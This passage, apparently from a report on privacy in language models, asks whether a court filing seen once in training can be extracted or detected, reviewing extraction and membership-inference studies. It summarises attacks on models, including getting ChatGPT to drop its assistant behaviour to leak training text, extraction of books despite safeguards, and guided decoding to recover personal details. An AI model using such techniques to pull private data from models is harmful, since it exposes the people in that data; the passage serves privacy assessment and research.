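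With enough controls, the tester could restore the conformal guarantee by treating each whole motion as one text. The tester would select private passages by the same rule in every motion, then score each motion by the probability of its most probable private passage. If the tester made a claim only if the filing scored above all of 999 control motions, the chance of a false claim would be at most 1 in 1,000. If the tester instead tested about 60 passages separately at that rate, the chance of at least one false claim could be as high as 6%. The guarantee still requires the filing to resemble the controls, which is hard to ensure if the tester chose the filing because its contents are unusual.

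Short facts need a different comparison, because a few tokens provide less evidence than 50. For a house number, the tester could keep the rest of the prompt fixed and rank the true number against every other plausible number. Its rank is also the number of guesses an extractor would need if they started with the model's most likely answer and worked down. Ranking works less well for the diagnosis, because the symptoms in the prompt already make the right answer more likely. The tester would have to check how highly the model ranks the true diagnosis in new motions with similar descriptions.

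The prompt should match what the extractor knows, so a test of what the employer could learn should start from the party's name. The controls then need an equivalent prompt.

### What a negative result leaves open

If no private passage passes the threshold, the model may still have memorized the document, because the test used only one kind of prompt and one set of sampling settings. The false-positive rate limits how often the test wrongly reports memorization, not how often it misses it. A prompt longer than 50 tokens might extract the passage, and a model that can't reproduce the paragraph might still state the diagnosis in other words.

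A negative result also doesn't show that the filing was absent from the training data. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, but the census found almost nothing.

Missed cases matter under European privacy law because a model that counts as anonymous falls outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, sets out the test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries even by accident, is "insignificant" for any person in the data. Regulators judge this case by case, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the cost, time and technology available. They should also consider direct access to the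 model, so a limit on queries or a filter on a chatbot's output isn't enough to show that the model is anonymous. A low average extraction rate isn't enough either, because one person's filing might still be easy to extract.

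## How often text with a single copy has been extracted

A test on one filing gives a result only for that filing. Estimating an extraction rate for all documents that appear once in training requires many passages with one copy each and a searchable copy of all the training data, and few studies have had both. The GPT-2 study is the usual starting point because some of the strings that Carlini and colleagues extracted appeared in only one training document. But those strings did not necessarily have a single copy, since one document can contain the same string hundreds of times.

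### One document, many occurrences

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2. A third started from an empty prompt, a third from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from 5 to 10 tokens of ordinary web text. At first they kept the samples GPT-2 gave the highest probability, and found only text that probably had many copies, such as the MIT software licence. They did better with rankings that compared GPT-2's probability for a sample with a smaller model's, or with how far a file-compression program could shrink the text.

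For "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", researchers took 100 GPT-2 samples from near the top of each of 18 rankings and searched the web for all 1,800. OpenAI then looked for matching runs of three words in the training data. Together, these checks confirmed 604 samples as memorized, 16 of which held contact details of private individuals. The success rate of about a third measures how well the rankings picked out memorized samples rather than how often GPT-2 memorized text. The study shows that text can be extracted when it appears in only one training document, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

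The 604 samples included random strings that nobody could guess, such as long identifiers. Carlini and colleagues list nine that each appear in only one document, repeated there between 10 and 311 times. Because GPT-2 was trained for about twelve epochs, even the least repeated string came up about 120 times in training.

Another experiment used one web page that lists links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening that the links share, generated 10,000 continuations and checked which links appeared. Of the thirteen links reported, the largest GPT-2 produced all ten that occur at least 33 times on the page. A link that occurs 33 times appears about 400 times over twelve passes through the training data. The model produced none of the three links that occur 8 or 17 times, even with a hint and a more thorough search. The smallest GPT-2 needed the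 hint to produce a link that occurs 359 times.

If GPT-2 had trained on the invented filing, an address that appears six times in the motion would have appeared about 72 times during training, less often than any of the nine strings. The account of the illness would have appeared twelve times.

The prompt also mattered. When Carlini and colleagues reused the same short prompts, they could not reliably reproduce any of the 273 samples that began with web text. The model produced nearly all of them with high probability when the prompt contained everything before the memorized part. The paralegal with the filing's opening page is therefore in a much better position to extract the rest than the researcher who samples at random.

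### Extraction by number of copies

The most direct recent figures come from Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They used models with public training data and built a searchable index of all of it. They drew 1,000 documents from each corpus, gave the model each document's first 50 tokens, and sampled ten continuations. They then grouped the documents by how often their first 100 tokens occur word for word in the corpus, and checked how often the model produced the true next 50 tokens.

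The table gives the share of continuations that were correct, with the number of documents in brackets. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained mostly on web pages.

| Model and corpus | One copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
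| DFM Decoder, English | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, web text | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, or about four passes over the average document, so its 0.9% is not a rate for one exposure. OLMo 3 may come closer to one exposure per copy if the index includes the deliberate repeats in the model's training mix. But 0.2% of the continuations for 86 documents is only two continuations, which is too few to establish a rate.

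Comma's 1.1% rate for documents with 2 to 9 copies comes from about four correct continuations, which is too few to show that a second copy makes little difference. The jump in the rate at ten or more copies is too large to be due to chance, but those 26 documents probably also differ in content from the rest.

The 0.9% extraction rate is an average over documents that differed widely. Comma returned the true continuation of about 31 of the 1,000 documents at least once in ten attempts, and for those documents it succeeded in about seven attempts out of ten. These figures imply that the single-copy successes came from between 8 and 17 of the 938 single-copy documents. So one or two in a hundred single-copy documents were fairly easy to extract, and Comma never reproduced the others in its ten attempts. It might reproduce some of them in 1,000 attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show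 this.

The test also covers only tokens 51 to 100 of each document. In a court filing, those tokens are probably in the caption, which lists the court, the parties and the case number. The account of the illness would come much later.

### Matches from anywhere in the corpus

Barmina and colleagues also searched each whole output, up to 256 tokens, for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. When Comma continued the opening of a document, 13.6% of its outputs contained such a run but only 2.15% gave the true continuation, so most of the long matches came from other documents.

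The rate was 5.1% for Comma and 0.4% for OLMo 3 when counting only runs whose first 50 tokens occur once in the corpus. With no prompt, the rates were 6.6% and 0.4%. Prompting with everyday sentences gave rates of 0.1% to 0.3%, depending on the model and corpus, and prompting with sentences from sources similar to the training data gave 0.3% to 1.1%.

The targeted test succeeds only if one chosen passage appears, while the test that produced the 5.1% figure succeeds if any single-copy passage in the corpus does. The figure is therefore not the chance of extracting a particular single-copy passage. It is useful to a researcher who will accept any passage, but the paralegal and the employer can learn almost nothing from it about the filing.

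The single-copy figures also depend on which matches count. If only the longest match in each output counts, Comma's 5.1% falls to about 2.6%. The higher figure presumably includes any output in which at least one long match has a single copy.

Whether a text counts as having a single copy also depends on its length. In Comma's unprompted output, the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred only once in the corpus in 18% of cases, while the whole match occurred only once in 50%. A longer passage has fewer exact copies because more tokens have to match, so even standard wording can count as unique if the match is long enough.

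### What the single-copy matches could be

All these counts use exact matching. If 5,000 code files open with the same licence but different authors' names, each opening can have only one exact copy. A model given the name in the prompt can still complete the rest, because it saw the same text in the other 4,999 files. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if the corpus contains any passage within a set number of edits of it, because the model has seen the content either way. If Barmina and colleagues had used this rule to count copies, some of the 938 documents would have moved into the groups with more copies.

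Huang and colleagues found that most of the apparently rare sequences Pythia could reproduce were templates or variations on common text. *Position* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from a review of earlier work.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained a classifier to sort memorized passages into types using the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. The classifier often misplaced passages that models had supposedly memorized from few copies and without a template. The paper concludes that these passages are not a separate kind of memorization and that text must be duplicated in training for a model to reproduce it verbatim. The result supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a passage memorized from one copy could produce the same attention pattern as a heavily copied one.

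Nobody has reported what Comma's single-copy successes contained. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching outputs per model and setting, but they chose full matches first and then the longest partial ones, regardless of the number of copies. When Comma continued document openings, 76 of the inspected outputs had a match of at least 50 tokens. Of these, 51 were code and 28 contained licence or copyright notices, with some overlap. Only nine were something other than code, licences or repetitive loops. If the single-copy successes were similar, the 0.9% would mostly describe software files, which have little in common with a motion about someone's health. Sorting the 8 to 17 documents by hand would show whether they were similar, which this sample can't do.

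The experiment also had no matched controls. Prediction without memorization is unlikely to explain the whole 0.9%, because a model rarely completed unseen 50-token suffixes in the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues. However, code and forms are easier to predict than encyclopedia articles.

### After more training on other text

DFM Decoder shows how further training affects extraction of the English text. Its developers trained Comma on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish and the rest from the original English corpus. The English tokens could have repeated only about 2% of that corpus, so few of the tested documents would have appeared in training again.

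Given the same document openings, DFM Decoder produced long matches with the English corpus in 11.4% of outputs, compared with Comma's 13.6%. The rate of correct continuations for single-copy documents fell from 0.9% to 0.8%. The extra training equalled 1.5% of Comma's original run and used a small learning rate, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might have removed more of the memorized text.

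Without a prompt, the drop looked much larger, from 17.7% to 1.9%, mainly because DFM Decoder usually wrote in Danish. With a single common English word as the prompt, the rate rose to 6.5%, compared with 10.9% for Comma. Someone who tested only unprompted output could wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten most of the English text.

### Combining prompts, model sizes and checkpoints

Most of these tests use one model and one form of prompt. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) considers an attacker who can try several of each. It samples 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data and counts a passage as extracted if any combination of prompt, model size and saved checkpoint returns the true next 50 tokens.

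Extraction rates were higher on average with larger models and longer prompts, but the passages extracted weren't always the same. Sometimes a short prompt worked where a long one failed, and even the smallest model tested produced some passages that the others didn't. Combining results from checkpoints at different points in training raised the extraction rate by more than half compared with a single checkpoint. Combining results across two of the three factors (model size, prompt length and checkpoint) gave two to three times the rate of the basic test. Combining results also extracted more from models trained on deduplicated data, although the rates were lower.

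This matters for the filing if a company trains several models on the same corpus. Failing to extract the filing from one model doesn't show that it can't be extracted from the others, and replacing an old model with a new one doesn't help if people can still use the old one.

More and colleagues don't report results by number of copies, so their multipliers may not hold for text with a single copy. They also assume that the tester can recognise the right answer, but the employer can't.

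The researchers also tested 2,000 personal details from Pythia's training data by giving the model the text before each one. The best single setup produced the correct detail within 100 tokens in 22.16% of cases. Combining model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.07%. Some of the gain could come from having more guesses, since the test had no controls for how often the models would produce similar details they had never seen.

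### Personal details and clues in the prompt

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used a stricter test on 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Given the preceding text, and using greedy decoding, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and Pythia with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. Wei and colleagues inserted court cases at known frequencies, but the number of copies of these items is unknown, so neither rate applies specifically to text with a single copy.

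The text before a personal detail often gives part of it away. A letterhead may print a fax number just before a phone number that differs in one digit. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of a detail the prompt already contains:

overlap = length of the longest run shared by the prompt and the detail ÷ length of the detail

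If the fax number is 555-0142 and the phone number 555-0143, six of the seven digits match and the overlap is about 0.86.

Researchers tested open models with up to 13 billion weights on text in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each e-mail address or phone number, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the e-mail addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the average was 0.85 for those it got right and 0.18 for those it missed. When the researchers kept only prompts with low overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

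Luo and colleagues conclude that clues in the prompt explain earlier reports of leaked personal data better than memorization does. Their results support this for their own models, but the method can discard real cases of memorization. A model may have memorized an e-mail address that contains its owner's name, so a high overlap between the prompt and the address doesn't show that the model guessed it. The measure also misses clues that depend on meaning, such as symptoms listed before a diagnosis.

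Models readily invent plausible e-mail addresses that belong to no one, so *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts only addresses that also appear in the training data. Using 5,000 prompts that named nobody, it recovered an average of 374 different addresses from GPT-J, matching them against the Enron e-mails the model was trained on. Many of these addresses probably occur in more than one e-mail, so this result is not evidence of single-copy extraction either.

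### Larger samples and chat products

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the search that the GPT-2 study had done by hand. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and looked for 50-token runs that also occur in the training data. They found 591,475 distinct runs from GPT-J. The earlier count for GPT-2 was only about 600, largely because checking candidates by hand was slow.

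They also compared random sampling with the standard prefix test on about 16,600 passages from GPT-J's training data. After several hundred billion tokens of output, sampling had produced only 36% of the passages that the model could complete from their true prefix. But about a quarter of the passages that sampling produced had failed the prefix test, so a passage that fails the test can still be extractable with another prompt.

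The gap was much wider for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. In ordinary use it appeared to reproduce almost no training text, because its developers had trained it to answer as an assistant. Nasr and colleagues found a way to make it stop answering as an assistant, and recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. When they gave the model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages, it completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had already produced all of them. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%.

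Some of the recovered text was personal. Researchers checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained contact details or other personal data that also appeared in a large collection of web text.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, reports 27,171 passages from ChatGPT and adds 23 from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original method no longer works on ChatGPT. A second method, which trains the chat model further, produced training text in more than 23% of attempts and could reconstruct particular news articles and books.

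We can't calculate from these passages how often single-copy text is extracted, because OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data. To check the output, Nasr and colleagues searched 9 terabytes of public web text. A match shows that a passage is online, but not how many copies the model trained on. The search is also more likely to find text with many copies, because such text is more likely to appear in the collection at least once. If ChatGPT output a court filing whose docket site was missing from the collection, the search would not count it. In the 2023 study, more than 93% of the recovered passages came out of the model only once, but that is a count of outputs, not of copies in the training data.

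Evidence from newer products concerns books instead of personal data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting copyrighted text from commercial models despite their safeguards, in tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025. GPT-4.1 was more resistant and refused to continue after producing about 4% of a book. The 2026 studies of personal data described above used Pythia, GPT-J and other older open models, which lack the safeguards of current chat products and are far smaller than the largest models.

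## Whether someone can tell that the document was used

The party who filed the motion already has its full text, so they don't need to extract it. They may only want to know whether a company trained on it, perhaps to support a complaint. Membership inference addresses that question. The employer would have a harder time finding out, because a membership test requires a copy of the text.

Knowing that a record was in the training data can itself expose private information. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where learning that someone took part can reveal that they have the disease. For a court filing that is already public, membership matters mainly as evidence of what the developer did.

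### Tests that use only the model in question

The simplest tests need only the probability that the model gives each token of the text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but users of a commercial product can get them only if its interface provides them.

The loss test described earlier flags texts with a low loss, so it tends to flag standard wording such as a certificate of service even if the model never saw that copy. A common correction divides the text's total loss by its size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so dividing by that size makes the test less likely to flag it.

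Min-K% looks only at the tokens the model finds hardest:

Min-K% score = average of log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest p

With K at 20, the score for a 3,000-token filing is an average over its 600 least predictable tokens. This excludes most of the standard wording but keeps rare names and odd details. The idea is that if a model trained on a text, even its least predictable tokens should have a fairly high probability. A variant called Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's score for how spread out the model's predictions are at that point.

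These scores still can't reliably separate how predictable a text is from the effect of training on it (*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, 2025).

### The likelihood-ratio attack

To separate the two, a tester can measure what the loss on the filing would be with and without training on it. That is the idea of LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It has four steps:

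1. Collect a large pool of text that includes the filing, and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. Their design and training should be as close as possible to those of the target model.
2. Measure the loss on the filing in every reference model. About half of the models will have trained on it.
3. Fit a normal curve to the losses from the models that trained on the filing, and another to the losses from the models that did not.
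4. Measure the target model's loss on the filing, ℓ, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The score is

Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where p_in is the curve for models that trained on the filing and p_out is the curve for the others. The tester answers "training text" if Λ is above a cutoff.

Suppose the two curves are centred on losses of 2.00 and 2.02 per token, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the target model's loss is 1.99. Λ is then about 2.7, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the filing as if it did not, which is weak evidence that it did.

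By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test using the same measurement can identify more training texts than LiRA at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are right. LiRA is somewhat less powerful when the losses don't follow a normal curve. An "offline" version needs less computation because it trains only models that leave the filing out. It then checks whether the target's loss is unusually low compared with theirs.

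LiRA requires training hundreds of copies of a model, which nobody outside a large developer could do. The developer could in principle, but searching its own training data would be much easier. LiRA is therefore more useful to researchers, as an estimate of how well any practical test could do, than to someone trying to find out whether a document was used.

### Why many high scores were wrong

Several tests once seemed to work well using only the target model, with AUCs of around 0.8. Researchers compared older texts with texts written after the model's training data ended, which it could not have seen. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen texts.

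Old and new articles differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by training a simple classifier on the words in each article, without access to any language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier caught 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. Such a classifier would also distinguish motions from 2019 and 2026, because they cite different cases and carry different dates.

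Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), avoided the gap in time between seen and unseen texts by taking both from the Pile, which has separate training and test parts. Most attacks then did little better than guessing. But the two parts overlap, so some of the "unseen" texts had close copies in the training data. Removing these copies from the unseen group alone makes the groups different again. Meeus and colleagues, in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs Are Rushing Nowhere*, found that a classifier based on word counts could tell the groups apart with an AUC as high as 0.86 on some sets cleaned this way.

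Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to split the texts. They took Pythia at step 97,000, about 95% of the way through its first pass over the training data, and used texts from before that step as the training texts and texts from after it as the unseen ones. The two groups contain the same kind of text because developers shuffle the training data. Classifiers that tried to tell the groups apart without access to Pythia scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which confirmed that the groups were alike.

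On this split, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none significantly better than chance. But the standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a real AUC of 0.52. Wei and colleagues' results for texts inserted once into Hubble's training data were also close to chance.

### Strong attacks on models trained for one epoch

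These results could mean that one exposure leaves no trace, or that the tests are too weak to detect one. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on up to 50 million web texts from C4, and attacked them with LiRA. For the results below, they trained each model for one epoch on about 20 tokens per weight and used 128 reference models per attack.

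| Weights in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attacks clearly detected some signal, but their AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, because going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The AUC also rose and fell as model size increased, which Hayes and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. But when they trained all the models on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

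More passes over the data had a much stronger effect. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one epoch. The same design reached 0.744 when trained for two epochs on half the data, which kept the total number of tokens the same. A 140-million-weight model trained on about 524,000 texts went from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) concludes that the risk from fine-tuning is substantially greater than researchers had thought.

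LiRA can have an average AUC of 0.68 without giving a dependable answer for any particular text. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million texts and attacked each model with LiRA. LiRA had a 54% chance of correctly identifying the average text as training data, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across models. A change in the order of the batches could reverse the verdict on a text.

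LiRA did better on long texts, on texts with distinctive words and on texts that the model saw late in training. The filing is much longer than the average C4 text, which has about 400 tokens, and its account of the illness is distinctive, so it might be easier to detect than most. The party could not know how late in training the model saw it.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 287 were not in it. The easiest of the other 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A text's LiRA rank did not correlate with how easy it was to extract.

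### One exposure with a nearly perfect comparison

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the closest test so far of the filing's situation. The Allen Institute for AI had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage, and had published the exact order of the data in that final stage. The researchers reran the final stage with some of its texts replaced by new documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how hard they were to predict, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip.

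The institute's own model trained on the same data in the same order, except for the replaced texts, so it shows what the losses would have been without the inserted documents. A real tester could never know this so exactly. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The inserted document in each pair appeared once, and a search of the training data had found no long matches for either document.

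On average, one exposure lowered the loss by 0.0221 per token, after subtracting the change in the held-out partner's loss. The difference was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs. A drop of 0.0221 raises the probability of each token by about 2%. Over a whole 3,000-token filing, the drops add up to 66, which would be easy to see if nothing else varied. Over a 50-token passage, they total only 1.1, which makes the passage about three times as probable. Tripling a probability of 10⁻²⁶ makes no practical difference to someone trying to extract the passage.

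The AUC depended on what the tester could compare the model with:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.519 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.517 |
| Min-K% | 0.527 |
| Best test using only the target model | 0.566 |
| Loss compared with the model from before the final stage | 0.603 |
| Loss compared with a model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| Loss compared with the same run without the documents | 0.767 |

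Loss, compression and Min-K% are almost equally weak here, although researchers developed the last two to improve on plain loss. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches its training and unseen texts on quality, date and vocabulary, and Min-K% averages 0.66 on those sets. Banaei and colleagues also matched how hard the texts were to predict, which may explain much of the difference in results, though the two studies did not test exactly the same models.

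Even with the ideal comparison, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for how much each document's loss varied from token to token raised this to 8.8%. With a separate cutoff for each kind of document, the unadjusted test caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full papers. The filing is closer in length to the papers, but its standard legal phrasing may make it more like the posts, which are often formulaic.

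Papers were hard to identify because the training also lowered the loss on papers that the model had never seen. The loss on these held-out papers fell by 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 drop that came from training on a particular paper. Most of the inserted text came from papers, and the model had become better at predicting papers in general. Similarly, a model that trained on thousands of other motions might look as if it had trained on this one.

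The party's copy of the filing might not match the developer's either. In a small side experiment, the model trained on text from papers' source files. The effect was only about a third as large when the researchers measured it on text from PDFs of the same papers. If the crawler fetched a motion as a scanned PDF and the party tests the word-processor draft, the party would probably lose part of an already weak signal.

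The time of exposure made little difference to the final result, unlike in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues. Documents seen early in the stage had a large effect at first, but at most 21% of it remained at the end. Documents seen late had a much smaller effect because the learning rate fell to zero over the stage, but up to 82% of it remained. These differences nearly cancelled out. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why later texts were easier to detect.

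After the full series of further training steps that turned the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because the effect varied more across documents.

The test worked much better on papers the model had seen more often. With a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 14% of papers seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. The chance of catching the filing in the earlier example, which had six exposures, would fall between the last two figures. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each number of exposures.

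### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that a test catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of unseen ones. How much a positive result means depends on how likely it was beforehand that the model trained on the text. If π is that prior probability, TPR the share of training texts caught and FPR the share of unseen texts wrongly flagged, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

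Precision is the share of flagged texts that really were in the training data. If half of 10,000 filings were in the training data, and the test correctly flags 250 of those and wrongly flags 50 others, its precision is 83%. If only 100 of the 10,000 were in the training data, the same test with the same error rates correctly flags 5 and wrongly flags 99, so its precision is about 5%.

A flag from this test makes the odds that the document was used five times higher, so the party also needs evidence of how likely that was before the test. Knowing that a crawler fetched the docket site would help, but not every crawled page ends up in the training data. Olmo 3's main training mix contained at most about a third of the ordinary web pages in its pool. If the probability before the test was one third, a flag would raise it to about 71%.

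The test by Banaei and colleagues gave similar results using the ideal comparison. At a 1% false-positive rate, its precision was 79% when half the documents were training texts, 17% when one in 20 were, and 0.8% when one in 500 were.

These figures assume that the tester knows which cutoff gives a 1% false-positive rate. In practice this is difficult, because the tester doesn't have a labelled set of the target model's training texts. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA with a cutoff chosen using only the reference models. They used classifiers for images and shopping records instead of language models, and trained 256 reference models for each setting.

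They also thought earlier tests had chosen targets that were too easy, because many had attacked models that were far more confident on their training examples than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, LiRA identified 10.3% of training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate when the model was trained in the usual way for such tests. This fell to 2.7% with standard precautions against overfitting, and to 0.5% when the model also started from one already trained on other images.

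With a 1% prior and a cutoff meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%, average precision also fell, from 95% for the first of these models to 67% with the precautions and 49% with the pretrained start. Precision varied widely between models, because a cutoff that suited the reference models often didn't suit the target.

Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the LiRA attack 12 times, changing only the random seed. It flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. Its overall ranking of images was much more stable. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence about any one record, even if the scores are useful for finding the kinds of record most at risk.

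The LiRA results probably carry over to large language models, at least in direction. LiRA's success was strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new examples to its loss on training examples. This ratio was 71 for the CIFAR-10 model trained in the usual way and 1.01 for a traffic-sign classifier on which LiRA had almost no reliable success. For a language model with a loss of about 2 per token, the effect of 0.0221 from one exposure corresponds to a ratio of about 1.01.

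### Using membership scores to extract text

Someone trying to extract text can also use membership scores. Suppose the paralegal prompts a model with the opening of a paragraph and gets 20 different continuations. The paralegal might be able to identify the one from the training data by using a score that separates training text from other text.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on 1,000 passages from the Pile, using a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave the model 50 tokens, generated 20 candidates for the next 50, and ranked the candidates with 11 scores. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, and the best of the other scores raised this to only 51.3%.

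The 50.8% extraction rate is for passages that each occur only once in the Pile, but they come from a public extraction contest whose organisers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. In the random sample by Barmina and colleagues, a larger model correctly continued single-copy documents in 0.9% of attempts. The contest passages show that some text with one exact copy is easy to extract, but not how common such text is. Exact counts also miss near-copies, so the model may have seen some of these passages more than once in slightly different forms.

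Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the top candidate. The plain probability separated correct candidates from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.826. A score that compared the candidate's probability with and without the preceding text reached 0.879. At a cutoff that accepted 5% of the incorrect candidates, this score accepted 41% of the correct ones.

The share of accepted candidates that are right also depends on the base rate. About half of the top candidates in this experiment were right, so about 89% of those accepted at that cutoff would be right. If only 1% of the top candidates were right, as might happen with ordinary single-copy documents, the figure would be about 8%.

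Membership scores can also guide the model while it is writing. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, look at passages that a model has nearly memorized, where greedy decoding would go wrong at only one or two tokens. At each step, they take the 20 most probable tokens and choose the one with the highest score:

score = 2f / (1.5h + 0.5)

Here f is the token's probability in the target model and h is its probability in a much smaller model, which has probably memorized less. Suppose the filing says the party has lupus. The target model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.5 and "lupus" 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "diabetes". If the small model gives "diabetes" 0.5 and "lupus" 0.02, then "diabetes" scores 0.80 and "lupus" scores 1.51, so the method picks "lupus".

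Chen and Shokri tested this on ten-token suffixes from the Pile, using Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights. When greedy decoding got one token wrong, the method recovered the whole suffix in about 5% to 9% of cases. With two wrong tokens, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. It also failed on about one in seven of the suffixes that greedy decoding got right. Based on their averages for the 6.9-billion-weight model, replacing greedy decoding with this method would lose nearly twice as many suffixes as it gained, so the method is more useful as an extra attempt.

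The score can also be high when the target model never trained on the filing. The target model may prefer "lupus" because it has learned from medical text which symptoms point to lupus, while the small model has not. Chen and Shokri did not control for the number of copies either, so their success rates don't apply specifically to documents seen once.

### Pooling weak signals

A signal that is too weak to settle the question for one document can be strong enough for many documents together. Dataset inference applies this idea to a whole collection. The tester compares the suspected documents with similar ones that the model can't have trained on, and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. For matched pairs, the number needed is roughly

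m ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation across pairs. The 1.64 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting real use at 80%. With their ideal comparison, Banaei and colleagues found a d of 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. With a model trained on the same data in another order, 14 are enough. With only the published model from before the final stage, d falls to about 0.27 and they put the number at 87. By the same approximation, a single pair with the ideal comparison would reveal real use only about 17% of the time.

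The party can't treat 60 passages from the filing as 60 documents, because passages from one document tend to be easy or hard to predict together and so aren't independent evidence. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 using the first 16 tokens to 0.726 using the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

The comparison documents also have to be of the same kind as the ones being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents doesn't correct this error. A law firm might compare its published motions with similar ones that it never made public, but a party with only one motion has no similar unpublished motions to compare it with.

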